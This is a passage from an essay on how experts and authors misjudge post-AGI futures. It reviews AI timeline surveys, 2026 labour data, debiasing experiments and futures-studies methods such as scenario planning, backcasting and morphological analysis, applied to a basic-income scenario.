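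Forecasts from larger groups of experts have hardly changed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that experts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050. A 2023 survey, reviewed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, put the date at 2047. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert on the institute's panel expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

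These surveys asked different people about different things, and the last one asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be well after AGI arrives. Still, it's odd that the predicted date stayed near 2050 while AI kept beating expectations. The spring panel also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a model had reached 3.1 hours.

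The 2023 survey may contain the best direct evidence of a bias toward the familiar among experts. Researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same odds for machines being able to fully take over every occupation only by 2116. Laws and customers who prefer humans can't explain the 69-year gap, because occupations are made of tasks and the question was about what would be possible. Perhaps people think of software when they read "task" but of somebody they know when they read "occupation."

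### Work and money in 2026

Most workplaces changed slowly even as AI solved famous problems. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, near the bottom of the range of annual growth rates for the past two years. If AI were already transforming the whole economy, productivity growth should be higher.

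Signs of change are stronger in how income is divided. International Business Times reported that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Economists expect this share to fall if machines replace labour, but it can also fall for other reasons, and it leaves out the self-employed.

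The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US counted 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than there would have been if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. They name AI as a possible cause, but high interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic could also explain part of the gap. The size of the gap also depends on whether the pre-pandemic trend is the right comparison.

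The missing jobs come from companies not hiring, rather than from layoffs, so the change is easy to overlook. The imaginary lawyer who rides to her office in 2045 would be 26 in 2026. If her firm stopped taking trainees, its partners would keep their desks and clients, and the office would look the same for years. Experts expect a similar pattern in technology, with the share of beginners among new hires at the biggest firms staying close to its current low, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

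Some forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities and overestimated its effects on society. Hinton and Altman made the second error, and forecasters in the AI Digest survey made both. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. They also underestimated AI's hacking skills by 20 points.

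But other social forecasts were too low. The survey's median forecast for the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the real figure was $30.4 billion. Most forecasters on the expert panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the result as 5.7%. He and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Companies can spend a great deal on AI before it changes what they produce. The record therefore supports the first half of the pattern well and the second half only for some effects.

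Opposite errors can also cancel out and go unnoticed. An author who underestimates what AI will be able to do in 2035 but overestimates how quickly offices will adopt it might describe a working day quite accurately.

### A delay or a lasting limit?

The gap between what AI can do and what it has changed could be a delay, as it was with electric motors in factories. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, and uses driverless cars as his example. He assumed that their share of American ride-hailing trips would double every year, from 0.27% at the end of 2024 to 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, which Mayland thought ignored how long it takes to get permission in city after city. A single year without growth, for instance after a bad accident, would cut his own figure for 2030 to under 9%. If he is right, what Musk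 forecast will still happen, but a decade or more later than he said.

The evidence on programming is less clear. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes a study, reported by Ars Technica, that found programmers with AI agents wrote more code but didn't finish more software, because people still had to review all the code. The need for human review may only delay the gains, if companies let AI do the reviewing once it makes few enough mistakes, or it may limit them for good, if companies always want a person to answer for the result.

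One test could be to track tasks that AI has done cheaply and reliably for several years. If people keep handing over more of that work even when the AI isn't improving, the gap is a delay. If the share stops rising well short of all of it, something else is holding it back, such as a law or a preference for humans. If the gap is a delay, new companies should also show large effects first, because they have no old routines to change. The averages from Gallup and McKinsey can't distinguish between these explanations, because they mix mature uses with ones that became possible a few months ago.

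Even a clear answer would apply only to AI that falls short of AGI. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish dated forecasts from conditional ones. Their example of a conditional forecast is Robin Hanson's 1994 claim that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. Low unemployment in 2026 is no evidence against Hanson's claim, because companies can't yet buy an AI that does everything their employees do.

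## Experiments on reducing these biases

Even AI researchers have underestimated AI progress, and students who knew about exponential growth bias still showed it. Psychologists have tested remedies other than knowledge by comparing people given a particular instruction or experience with people given something else. Several worked, but the experimenters usually measured the effects only a few minutes later. Nobody seems to have tested one on people imagining a world after AGI.

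### Less familiar creatures

The simplest remedy is to ask people for something stranger. In *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, Ward and Sifonis (1997) had 105 college students invent extraterrestrials under three sets of instructions. Students told to make their animals wildly different from those on Earth added more variations, but kept symmetrical bodies and the usual senses. Those asked only for living things departed further, perhaps because the word "animal" prompts familiar examples. If so, asking how people get what they need in 2045 might produce answers less like the present than asking about "the economy" would.

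In *The Role of Specificity and Abstraction in Creative Idea Generation* (2004), Ward, Patterson and Sifonis encouraged some students to think in general terms before inventing creatures, for example about what a creature would need to survive, and others to think of particular Earth animals. The first group invented more original creatures. Giving people examples to avoid works less well, because it can make them stick to those examples more.

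Another approach is to first disrupt people's habits of thought by showing them something impossible. *Experiencing the impossible and creativity* (Wiseman and Watt, 2022) reviews the research on this. In one experiment, Ritter and colleagues had students walk for three minutes through a virtual university cafeteria. Students who saw objects grow or defy gravity then thought of more varied uses for everyday objects than students who saw normal versions of the same events. They also did better than students who had only watched a film of the impossible cafeteria, which suggests that watching a strange film may not be enough.

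Blanco-Herrera and colleagues used a version of the alien task. People who had just played Minecraft, a game in which players build their own worlds, drew less humanlike aliens than people who had played a racing game or watched television. They also did better than Minecraft players who had been told to be creative, so the instruction may have done harm. But in a smaller study, Minecraft made no difference to creativity. In another experiment, pupils who watched a science fiction film scored higher than a comparison group on a creativity test, but their designs for robot vehicles were no more creative.

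As Wiseman and Watt point out, most of these experimenters tested people immediately. An author needs an effect that lasts for months.

### Better guesses about growth

In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast tested two remedies on Americans recruited online (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*). In one experiment, they warned some participants that many people forget the virus spreads faster each day, and told them that American cases were doubling every three days. These participants gave a more accurate account of the past week's cases than those who got no warning, though they still understated the growth. The warning included the doubling time, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from being warned and how much from knowing that figure.

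The other experiment avoids this problem, because everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time. Some people estimated the number 15 days ahead directly, while others worked towards it in five steps of three days. Those who used steps gave final estimates that were 173% higher on average, and they also supported social distancing more. Lammers and colleagues measured both effects immediately.

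*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) repeated the steps experiment with 124 German students. The students learned that the United States had about 25,000 coronavirus cases on 22 March 2020 and 50,000 three days later, then estimated the number on 9 April. Those told to keep doubling, and given space to write down each step, gave estimates 142% higher than the rest. They were also more willing to accept limits on meeting people, but not clearly more willing to accept masks or closed restaurants. Jäckle and Ettensperger suspected that 10 to 15% of the original American participants had answered carelessly, which would have pushed their estimates up.

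Doubling 50,000 five times gives 1.6 million. But the United States had fewer than half a million confirmed cases on 9 April, because growth had slowed. A student who followed the steps perfectly would have overestimated the real figure more than threefold, even though she had corrected her exponential growth bias.

Changing the question can also help. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked Swiss students to estimate a disease's number of cases from its daily growth rate, and 90% guessed too low. The researchers asked other students how long it would take to reach a million cases. Of those given the daily growth rate, 42% underestimated the growth, compared with 21% of those given the doubling time. The median answer in both of these groups was exactly right. People might forecast AI progress better if they ask when AI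 will be able to complete a month-long project, instead of how long a project it will be able to complete in 2029.

The best evidence that a remedy can change real decisions comes from rural China. Song (2020), in *Financial Illiteracy and Pension Contributions*, randomly assigned more than 1,000 households to three groups. All three heard how a new pension scheme worked. The second group also saw what they would receive at different levels of contribution, and the third saw the same figures and had a lesson on compound interest. According to the local government's records, the lesson raised that year's contributions by about 40%, while the figures alone raised them by 15 to 19%. The lesson helped most among people who had underestimated compound interest, though it only partly corrected their misunderstanding. Schonger and Sele cite other experiments in which teaching had almost no effect.

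### Several futures instead of one

In scenario planning, people think through several futures instead of predicting one. Its supporters hope this will make people less sure of the future they already expected. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, found some support for this among business students, who gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins after working with scenarios. He thought scenarios counteracted people's overconfidence in their first guess by exploiting another bias, the conjunction fallacy.

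But Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges just because he asked them twice. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) included one in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, giving 186 people no scenario, one scenario or two, and asking for forecasts covering the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people who saw a second, opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts from the first and were more confident in them.

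Scenarios can also make forecasts less accurate. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, showed 68 business students the past 20 weeks of demand for six invented phones and tablets. Demand varied at random around 125, so 125 was the best forecast for the next week. Students who saw only the numbers missed it by 17 on average. Those who also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario missed it by 23 or 24, and were just as overconfident. When demand had been high in the latest week, they seem to have believed the optimistic scenario and ignored the pessimistic one. Someone who reads a fast and a slow AI scenario in the week of an impressive release might likewise believe the fast one and ignore the slow one.

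Working experts may react differently from students. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran day-long workshops on American ports, roads and railways, in which experts judged investments for the next 30 years. In one workshop, the experts' average confidence was 81% both before and after, although they changed about 70% of their judgments. The researchers had randomly assigned each expert to one scenario. Experts who changed their minds about an investment became more favourable 63% of the time if their group had found it useful in that scenario, and 31% of the time if their group had found it wasteful. There was no group without scenarios. So a scenario can probably get experts to plan for the kind of world it describes, whether strange or familiar.

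Two experiments had better results. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, though the students rated that quality themselves.

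Healey and Hodgkinson's *Overcoming strategic persistence* (2024) tested a way to reduce something close to a bias toward the familiar. People played a business game in which a strategy that had worked stopped working. Players who imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and switch to it. The exercise helped less if a player had done very well with the old strategy, so economists and forecasters who have done well by betting on continuity may be the hardest to help.

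A simpler remedy is to ask people why they might be wrong. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) describe experiments in which giving reasons against a favoured view affected people's confidence more than giving reasons for it, perhaps because people rarely look for opposing reasons unless asked. Hu and Simmons (2023) had people spread their probability over every possible outcome in ten studies of predictions about sports and other people's preferences. They expected this to reduce overconfidence, but it usually made it worse, and seemed to reinforce what people already believed. An author who thinks that law firms will survive AGI may therefore learn more from writing down three ways they could disappear than from giving a probability to each of ten futures.

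### Stranger is not the same as more accurate

Researchers who study invented creatures usually measure the creatures' originality. Originality isn't evidence of accuracy, though it is a sensible goal for a novelist. Wiseman and Watt mention a survey in which people who read or watched more science fiction and fantasy were more inclined to think that telepathy and time travel might one day be possible. Their expectations are stranger than most people's, but probably wrong.

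Accuracy is easier to measure in the other experiments, but the experimenters often chose tasks in which more change was the right answer. Healey and Hodgkinson designed their game so that players had to switch strategies to succeed. If the old strategy had still been best, imagining other futures might have made players do worse. Any remedy that makes everyone expect more change will help people who expect too little but harm those who already expect too much, such as Kahn and Wiener, who expected about twice as many inventions by 2000 as arrived.

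The remedies most likely to help with post-AGI worlds don't push forecasts in a fixed direction. Looking for reasons against one's own view can weaken a radical forecast as well as a cautious one. An author who thinks about needs before institutions can still keep an institution that meets a need. Estimating growth in steps helps with the arithmetic, provided the author also asks whether the growth will continue.

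### A trial for post-AGI worlds

Nobody can yet score a description of 2045 for accuracy, but researchers could score how well it passes the premise check.

Each participant would read a page of premises and write a short account of a working day in that world. The premises would undermine some familiar details and protect others. For example, if AI can do any desk work for a dollar an hour but the law requires a human judge in every trial, a payroll clerk would need explaining and a judge wouldn't. Beforehand, a panel of people who expect fast change and people who expect slow change would sort twenty details into these two kinds, dropping any they couldn't agree on. Since short accounts leave a lot out, researchers would also ask each participant afterwards whether each detail still exists in their world, and why.

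One group would plan their account however they liked. A second would try to make their world wildly different from today's. A third would first list what any society has to get done, such as feeding people and settling disputes, and then decide who or what does each job. All three groups would have the same amount of time.

The outcome measure would be the share of undermined details that people changed or justified, minus the share of protected details that they changed without a good reason. Judges who didn't know which group a participant was in would assess the reasons. The results might look like these invented figures:

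| Group | Undermined details changed or justified | Protected details changed without good reason | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own plan | 40% | 10% | 30 |
| Wildly different | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| Needs first | 70% | 15% | 55 |

Here the second group would have imagined the strangest worlds without being any better at working out what the premises imply. It would have ranked first in a trial that measured only originality.

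With 150 people in each group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between two groups. They should repeat the test three months later with new premises and no reminder of the instructions.

Participants could also forecast twenty figures that will be known within a year, some of which have been changing quickly, such as AI's scores on new tests, and some slowly, such as employment. If the third group did better on the premises but no better on the forecasts, thinking about needs first would have helped people reason about an imagined world but not judge which world to expect.

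## Methods from futures studies for departing from the present

Futures studies, also called foresight, builds and compares possible futures to inform decisions. Its practitioners have spent decades developing methods to help people imagine futures that differ from the present in more than technology, but they have rarely tested whether these methods work. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) still had to begin by clarifying what people in the field meant by a "scenario". According to *Methodologies in Futures Studies and Foresight* (Hines, 2026), practitioners now largely agree on the main steps of a project, while new techniques for carrying them out keep appearing.

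In the scenario "AI does most jobs and people live on a basic income," the government regularly pays everyone, whether or not they work. The scenario sounds radical, but it still assumes that money exists, that a government can afford to pay, and that each person needs an income.

### Four kinds of future

Jim Dator taught futures studies for four decades, mostly at the University of Hawaii. He found that most people start out expecting whatever is happening now to continue. Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, describes an exercise meant to weaken that belief, using four kinds of future:

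- Continued growth, the official view of nearly every government.
- Collapse, from any cause, to extinction or a simpler way of life.
- Discipline, in which people limit growth and organise life around a value such as religion or love of the land.
- Transformation, in which technology changes everything, including human beings.

Organisers split people into groups of up to ten and give each group a description of one future, without showing it the others. They tell people not to argue about whether that future will happen. Each group first works out what most people would do all day, which of today's problems would be gone and which new ones would replace them. It waits until after this to judge how likely and desirable its future is, and to list what to do now to encourage the good parts and prevent the bad ones.

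The sentence about basic income describes continued growth. In a collapse, the payments might stop after people had forgotten how to do the jobs. A disciplined society might ban AI from some work and expect people to look after their neighbours in return for the money. For transformation, Dator once gave students a world where artificially intelligent beings do almost all the work and today's economic and political systems are no longer major forces. A basic income would make little sense there. Yet even in that world, only humans have feelings or a "soul".

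These futures differ in kind, whereas the "three bears" method mentioned in Policy Horizons Canada's *Scenarios and Results* (2018) produces futures with a small, medium or large change. A three bears version of the sentence might vary only the size of the payment.

Dator also claims that all four kinds are equally probable in the long run, but gives no evidence for it. The claim is also hard to apply. He gave those same students five futures, two of them versions of continued growth, so anyone who treated all five as equally likely would have given growth a 40% chance instead of 25%. The claim works better as a rule for dividing attention than as a forecast.

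In *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not*, Dator adds a rule: "Any useful idea about the futures should appear to be ridiculous." He argues that new technologies permit new behaviour and values, which seem stupid or obscene at first and normal later. The rule is aimed at people who reject an idea because it sounds odd. It doesn't imply that odd ideas are usually right. Human hibernation by the year 2000, for example, sounded ridiculous and didn't happen. Dator admits that some ideas deserve ridicule, and he expects futurists to find evidence for the rest.

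### Working backwards and outwards

In backcasting, people choose a future they want and work back to the present, asking at each step what would have to come first. This stops them from treating current trends as the limit of what is possible. The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method in 1982 in work on energy policy.

Suppose we backcast from the goal that by 2045 everyone in a country can live comfortably without a job. Before then, the government has to raise the money without relying on taxes on wages. Before that, it has to be able to find and tax the profits from AI, including those that companies have moved abroad. Backcasting adds a transition that the stated goal leaves out, and shows that the new tax has to work before wages disappear. But the transition has to start from the current tax system, so its first few steps tend to keep today's institutions.

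The futures wheel, which the American futurist Jerome Glenn invented in 1971, helps people avoid changing one thing and leaving everything else alone, as *The Jetsons* seems to do. People write a change in the middle of a page, put its direct consequences in a ring around it, and then add the consequences of those. For example, if people live on a basic income, they no longer have to be near an employer, so rents might fall in big cities and rise by the sea. Trade unions might also lose their members, which would remove one of the organisations most likely to defend the payments.

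A futures wheel is good for finding consequences that people had overlooked, but each link in it is a guess, so a long chain probably contains at least one wrong guess.

### Listing the variables

The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis in the 1940s. To use it, people list the variables that matter, list possible values for each, and consider every combination. They then compare the values in pairs and discard any combination that contains a contradictory pair. The method is useful when people usually make several assumptions together, because it includes combinations in which only some of those assumptions hold.

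Here is a small version for the basic income:

| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Who owns the AI? | Investors; a government; the AIs themselves |
| What do people receive? | Money; goods and services; shares in AI companies |
| Who sets the amount? | Voters; the AI's owners; a fixed rule nobody can change |
| Whom does it cover? | One country; the whole world |

There are 54 combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 2). People can't receive shares in the AI if a government owns all of it or the AIs own themselves, and removing those cases leaves 42. In 18 of the 42, people receive money, as the original sentence requires. Most readers probably picture only one of these, in which investors own the AI and voters in one country set the payment.

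In one of the stranger combinations, AIs own themselves and supply everyone on Earth with food and housing under a rule nobody can change. This arrangement has no money, taxes or elections, though it does have ownership and rules. Morphological analysis can only recombine values that somebody has thought of. If the table had left out "the AIs themselves" as a possible owner, the remaining 30 combinations would all have had human owners.

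*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applied the method to advanced AI, including AGI. It used 14 variables, such as how fast AI improves and how strong international rules are, each with several possible values. By the paper's count, this gave more than 15 million combinations. To make these manageable, the researchers surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and others, and received 79 responses on how likely each value was and 42 on how much it would matter. A computer program then grouped pairs of values with similar ratings, as raw material for scenarios.

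Kilian and colleagues' respondents gave 42% to advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, 66% to 20 to 40 years and 43% to over 40 years. These ratings add up to 151% because people rated each time range separately. The researchers also scored pairs of outcomes by averaging their ratings. A fast takeoff got 45% and AI in the hands of a small group got 38%, so the pair scored 41.5%. Reading that score as the probability of both would be the conjunction fallacy, because the chance of both can't exceed 38%. Kilian and colleagues say they wanted to map plausible futures, not predict one, but an analyst who uses such scores to choose scenarios could still choose badly.

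The values they listed also keep the familiar assumption that humans develop advanced AI. The possible developers are a coalition, a nation, an institution or an individual, so none of the 15 million combinations includes advanced AI developed by AIs themselves.

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) used morphological analysis to study the long-term future of technology on Earth. The researchers scored the consistency of pairs of values from 0 (none) to 3 (high) and kept pairs that scored at least 2. The language model Claude supplied arguments, and people made the final judgments. This is quicker than judging every pair unaided, but a model's cultural defaults could influence which pairs seem consistent.

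### Four questions for an AI scenario

Two values can be consistent with each other and still need an explanation. For example, voters could set the payment in a world where AIs own themselves, but that leaves open why the AIs would obey. Premise checking is meant to catch such gaps by asking what else would have to be true for each familiar thing in the scenario to survive.

Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* ends with questions for economists that work just as well for anyone describing life after AGI. Here they are, applied to the basic income:

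- Are AIs agents? If they are only tools, somebody directs them, and the author should say who. If they choose their own actions, she needs a reason for them to keep working for people.
- Do AIs consume? They might want land and electricity for purposes of their own. Suppose someone receives $2,000 a month and spends half on housing and energy. If those prices triple and everything else becomes 90% cheaper, the same life costs $3,100.
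- Do AIs own capital? If they do, the government has to tax AIs to pay people.
- What system of government does the scenario assume? It seems to be one that keeps supporting people whose work it doesn't need. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives reasons to doubt that it would, so the author should explain why it does.

The first half of the sentence needs checking too. Even if AI does most jobs, people may not need a basic income. In Restrepo's model, workers as a group earn more after AGI. So the author has to add that wages fell or that many people can't find work.

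A repaired version might say that AI does most jobs and wages have collapsed, that people still own the AI, that the law reserves enough land and electricity for people, and that the government keeps paying because citizens still control the army. Money, human owners and elections all survive, but for stated reasons that a critic can dispute. If the payments depend on these conditions, they did in the original version too, so writing the conditions down doesn't make that future less likely, even though the longer description makes it look less likely.

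### From headlines to metaphors

Premise checking takes the author's description of the problem for granted. Sohail Inayatullah developed causal layered analysis to question that description (*Causal Layered Analysis*, 1998). The first of its four layers, the "litany", is what the news reports, usually as alarming trends. Under it are social causes, then the worldview that makes those causes seem natural, and finally the myths and metaphors that give the worldview its emotional force.

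Inayatullah's clearest example is city parking. At the surface level, the problem seems to be too few spaces, so the city should build more. An analyst who looks at causes might suggest working from home. At deeper levels, people might ask why cars matter so much, or why anyone needs a designated "parking space", since many cities in poorer countries have few.

The basic income could go through the same layers:

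1. The headline is that AI is taking people's jobs, and the government should replace their pay.
2. The causes include who owns the AI and why wages fell. People might respond by spreading ownership, so that they receive dividends and depend less on the government.
3. The worldview is that a person normally earns a living, and that anyone who doesn't needs help. A society that thought of people mainly as members of families or communities might give resources to a village and let it decide how to share them.
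4. The metaphor is a safety net, which suggests that recipients have fallen and should climb back up. If people thought of AI as an inheritance from everyone who had contributed to human knowledge, they might see the payments as their own property.

By the fourth layer, the imagined future no longer has to include the jobs or the helpful government. But the metaphors that replace them, an inheritance and a village, are as familiar as a salary. The method can still help, because an author who has compared several metaphors is less likely to mistake one of them for a fact about the future.

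The procedure doesn't establish which metaphor is right, or whether the analyst has found the one people hold. Inayatullah says arguing about which idea belongs in which layer defeats the purpose. He wants to open up alternatives, and says the method isn't useful for prediction.

### How much evidence is there?

Few published uses of these methods concern AGI, and those on AI more broadly offer little evidence of whether the methods improved anyone's thinking. *AI Future Envisioning with PLACARD* (2024) describes a workshop on the future of AI that drew on causal layered analysis. Its organisers concluded that the outcome was more about the methods than about AI. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop that resembled backcasting, in which participants imagined desirable futures ten years ahead and then turned them into plans of action. The design could not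 show whether participants imagined a less familiar future than they would have otherwise.

Dator's exercise has had much larger audiences. In August 2006, more than 500 people in Hawaii walked into rooms that his colleagues had turned into four versions of the islands in 2050, with sounds, objects and actors. Each person spent 45 minutes in each of two futures. Scribes recorded their reactions, which the organisers used for planning, but reactions on the day can't show whether anyone's expectations changed permanently. Dator also suggests telling participants that most groups found a way to live well in their future, as evidence that there is no "worst case scenario". This is weak evidence, because participants are instructed to respond positively.

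Most of the other support is practitioners' judgment. Inayatullah's website, Metafuture, says causal layered analysis has been "used successfully" with governments, companies and communities, but does not define success. Kaufman, in *What Can Futurists Teach Us about Imagination?*, left a retreat with professional futurists convinced that people can learn to think as futurists do. This was an impression from a discussion, and the organisers themselves were asking how to evaluate the skill.

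*Scenario methods*, by FoAM, a network of artists and researchers, quotes a study that applied four methods, including Dator's and Inayatullah's, to the same material. The methods produced different stories and insights, so the choice of method matters. But the study was exploratory and didn't determine which stories were more accurate or better at changing people's minds.

*The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios* (Crawford and Wright, 2022) assessed 213 scenarios from the first wave of the pandemic against standards for good process and content. Most of the reported processes fell toward the lower end. This is evidence that scenario practice is often poor, but not that better practice improves forecasts or decisions.

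In *The Means to Reach Further*, La Fontaine (2014) questioned a central assumption of the field, that seeing several futures makes people less committed to the one they already expect. He argued that it may have no effect, or may even strengthen their commitment, because people fall back on automatic habits of thought. He based this on existing research and interviews with ten experts, and didn't test it on workshop participants. The controlled trials of scenario planning had mixed results, which is consistent with his doubts. Conway, in *Exploring the Links between Neuroscience and Foresight*, notes that nearly everyone in the field talks about challenging assumptions, but few explain how a workshop does it.

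### Objections and replies

Methods for escaping the familiar can reflect the culture of the people who invented them. Inayatullah found that common Western images of the future, such as a fork in the road, rarely made sense in workshops elsewhere. People in Asia and the Pacific offered other images, including a coconut and a car with a blindfolded driver. The Institute for the Future (IFTF) quotes Dator as admitting that his four categories do "violence" to the variety of people's images, though he says they cover every culture he has encountered. But he excludes images in which the future is much like the past or is in God's hands. Many people have held these views, and leaving them out is part of the reason his categories fit every culture.

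Practitioners respond by adding methods from other traditions. Bisht (2017) developed and tried out one based on Kaavad, an Indian form of storytelling that uses a painted wooden shrine with panels that open. Such methods give people more ways to imagine the future, but culture still influences the exercise.

Groups can also drift back to whatever everyone finds acceptable. Dator's groups answer their questions jointly, and the full process ends with a future that the whole community prefers. If nine people in a group want cash payments and one suggests that AIs might own themselves, a summary of the group's agreement would omit the only suggestion that questions human ownership. The organisers of the workshop on openness in AI chose not to seek consensus, citing research that it suppresses minority views. Dator partly addresses this problem by having everyone write down their answers anonymously.

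Practitioners disagree about whether facilitators help. FoAM's *Four Generic Futures* warns that without careful guidance, Dator's four futures turn into "unimaginative cliches". Dator thinks groups do better without facilitators because they tend to take too much control. An experiment could settle this fairly easily by randomly giving some groups a facilitator and having judges compare the results.

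A more serious worry is that forcing people to imagine strange futures could make their forecasts worse. Suppose continued growth has a 70% chance over the next ten years. Someone who leaves Dator's exercise believing that all four kinds of future are equally likely would give it 25%. No one seems to have directly tested how often this happens.

Practitioners usually reply that they want to prepare people, not predict the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this argument by comparing planning for AGI to defence planning, where officials prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. It warns against planning only for "comfortable, seemingly probable futures".

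The reply is partly right. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now to set up its new tax on AI profits, and that this would save $20 billion if wages collapsed. The tax is worth setting up if the chance of a collapse is above 5%, so officials don't need to agree on whether it is 10% or 60%. But they still have to judge whether it is above 5%, because a government can't afford to prepare for every strange future.

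Planners need less foresight if they decide in advance what would change their plan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that planners who expect AGI to be far off should reconsider if AI can complete weeks-long software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. A government could similarly agree to introduce a new tax once wages fall below some share of national income. This works only if the warning comes early enough. If the tax takes five years to set up and wages could collapse in two, the government has to start before it sees the signal.
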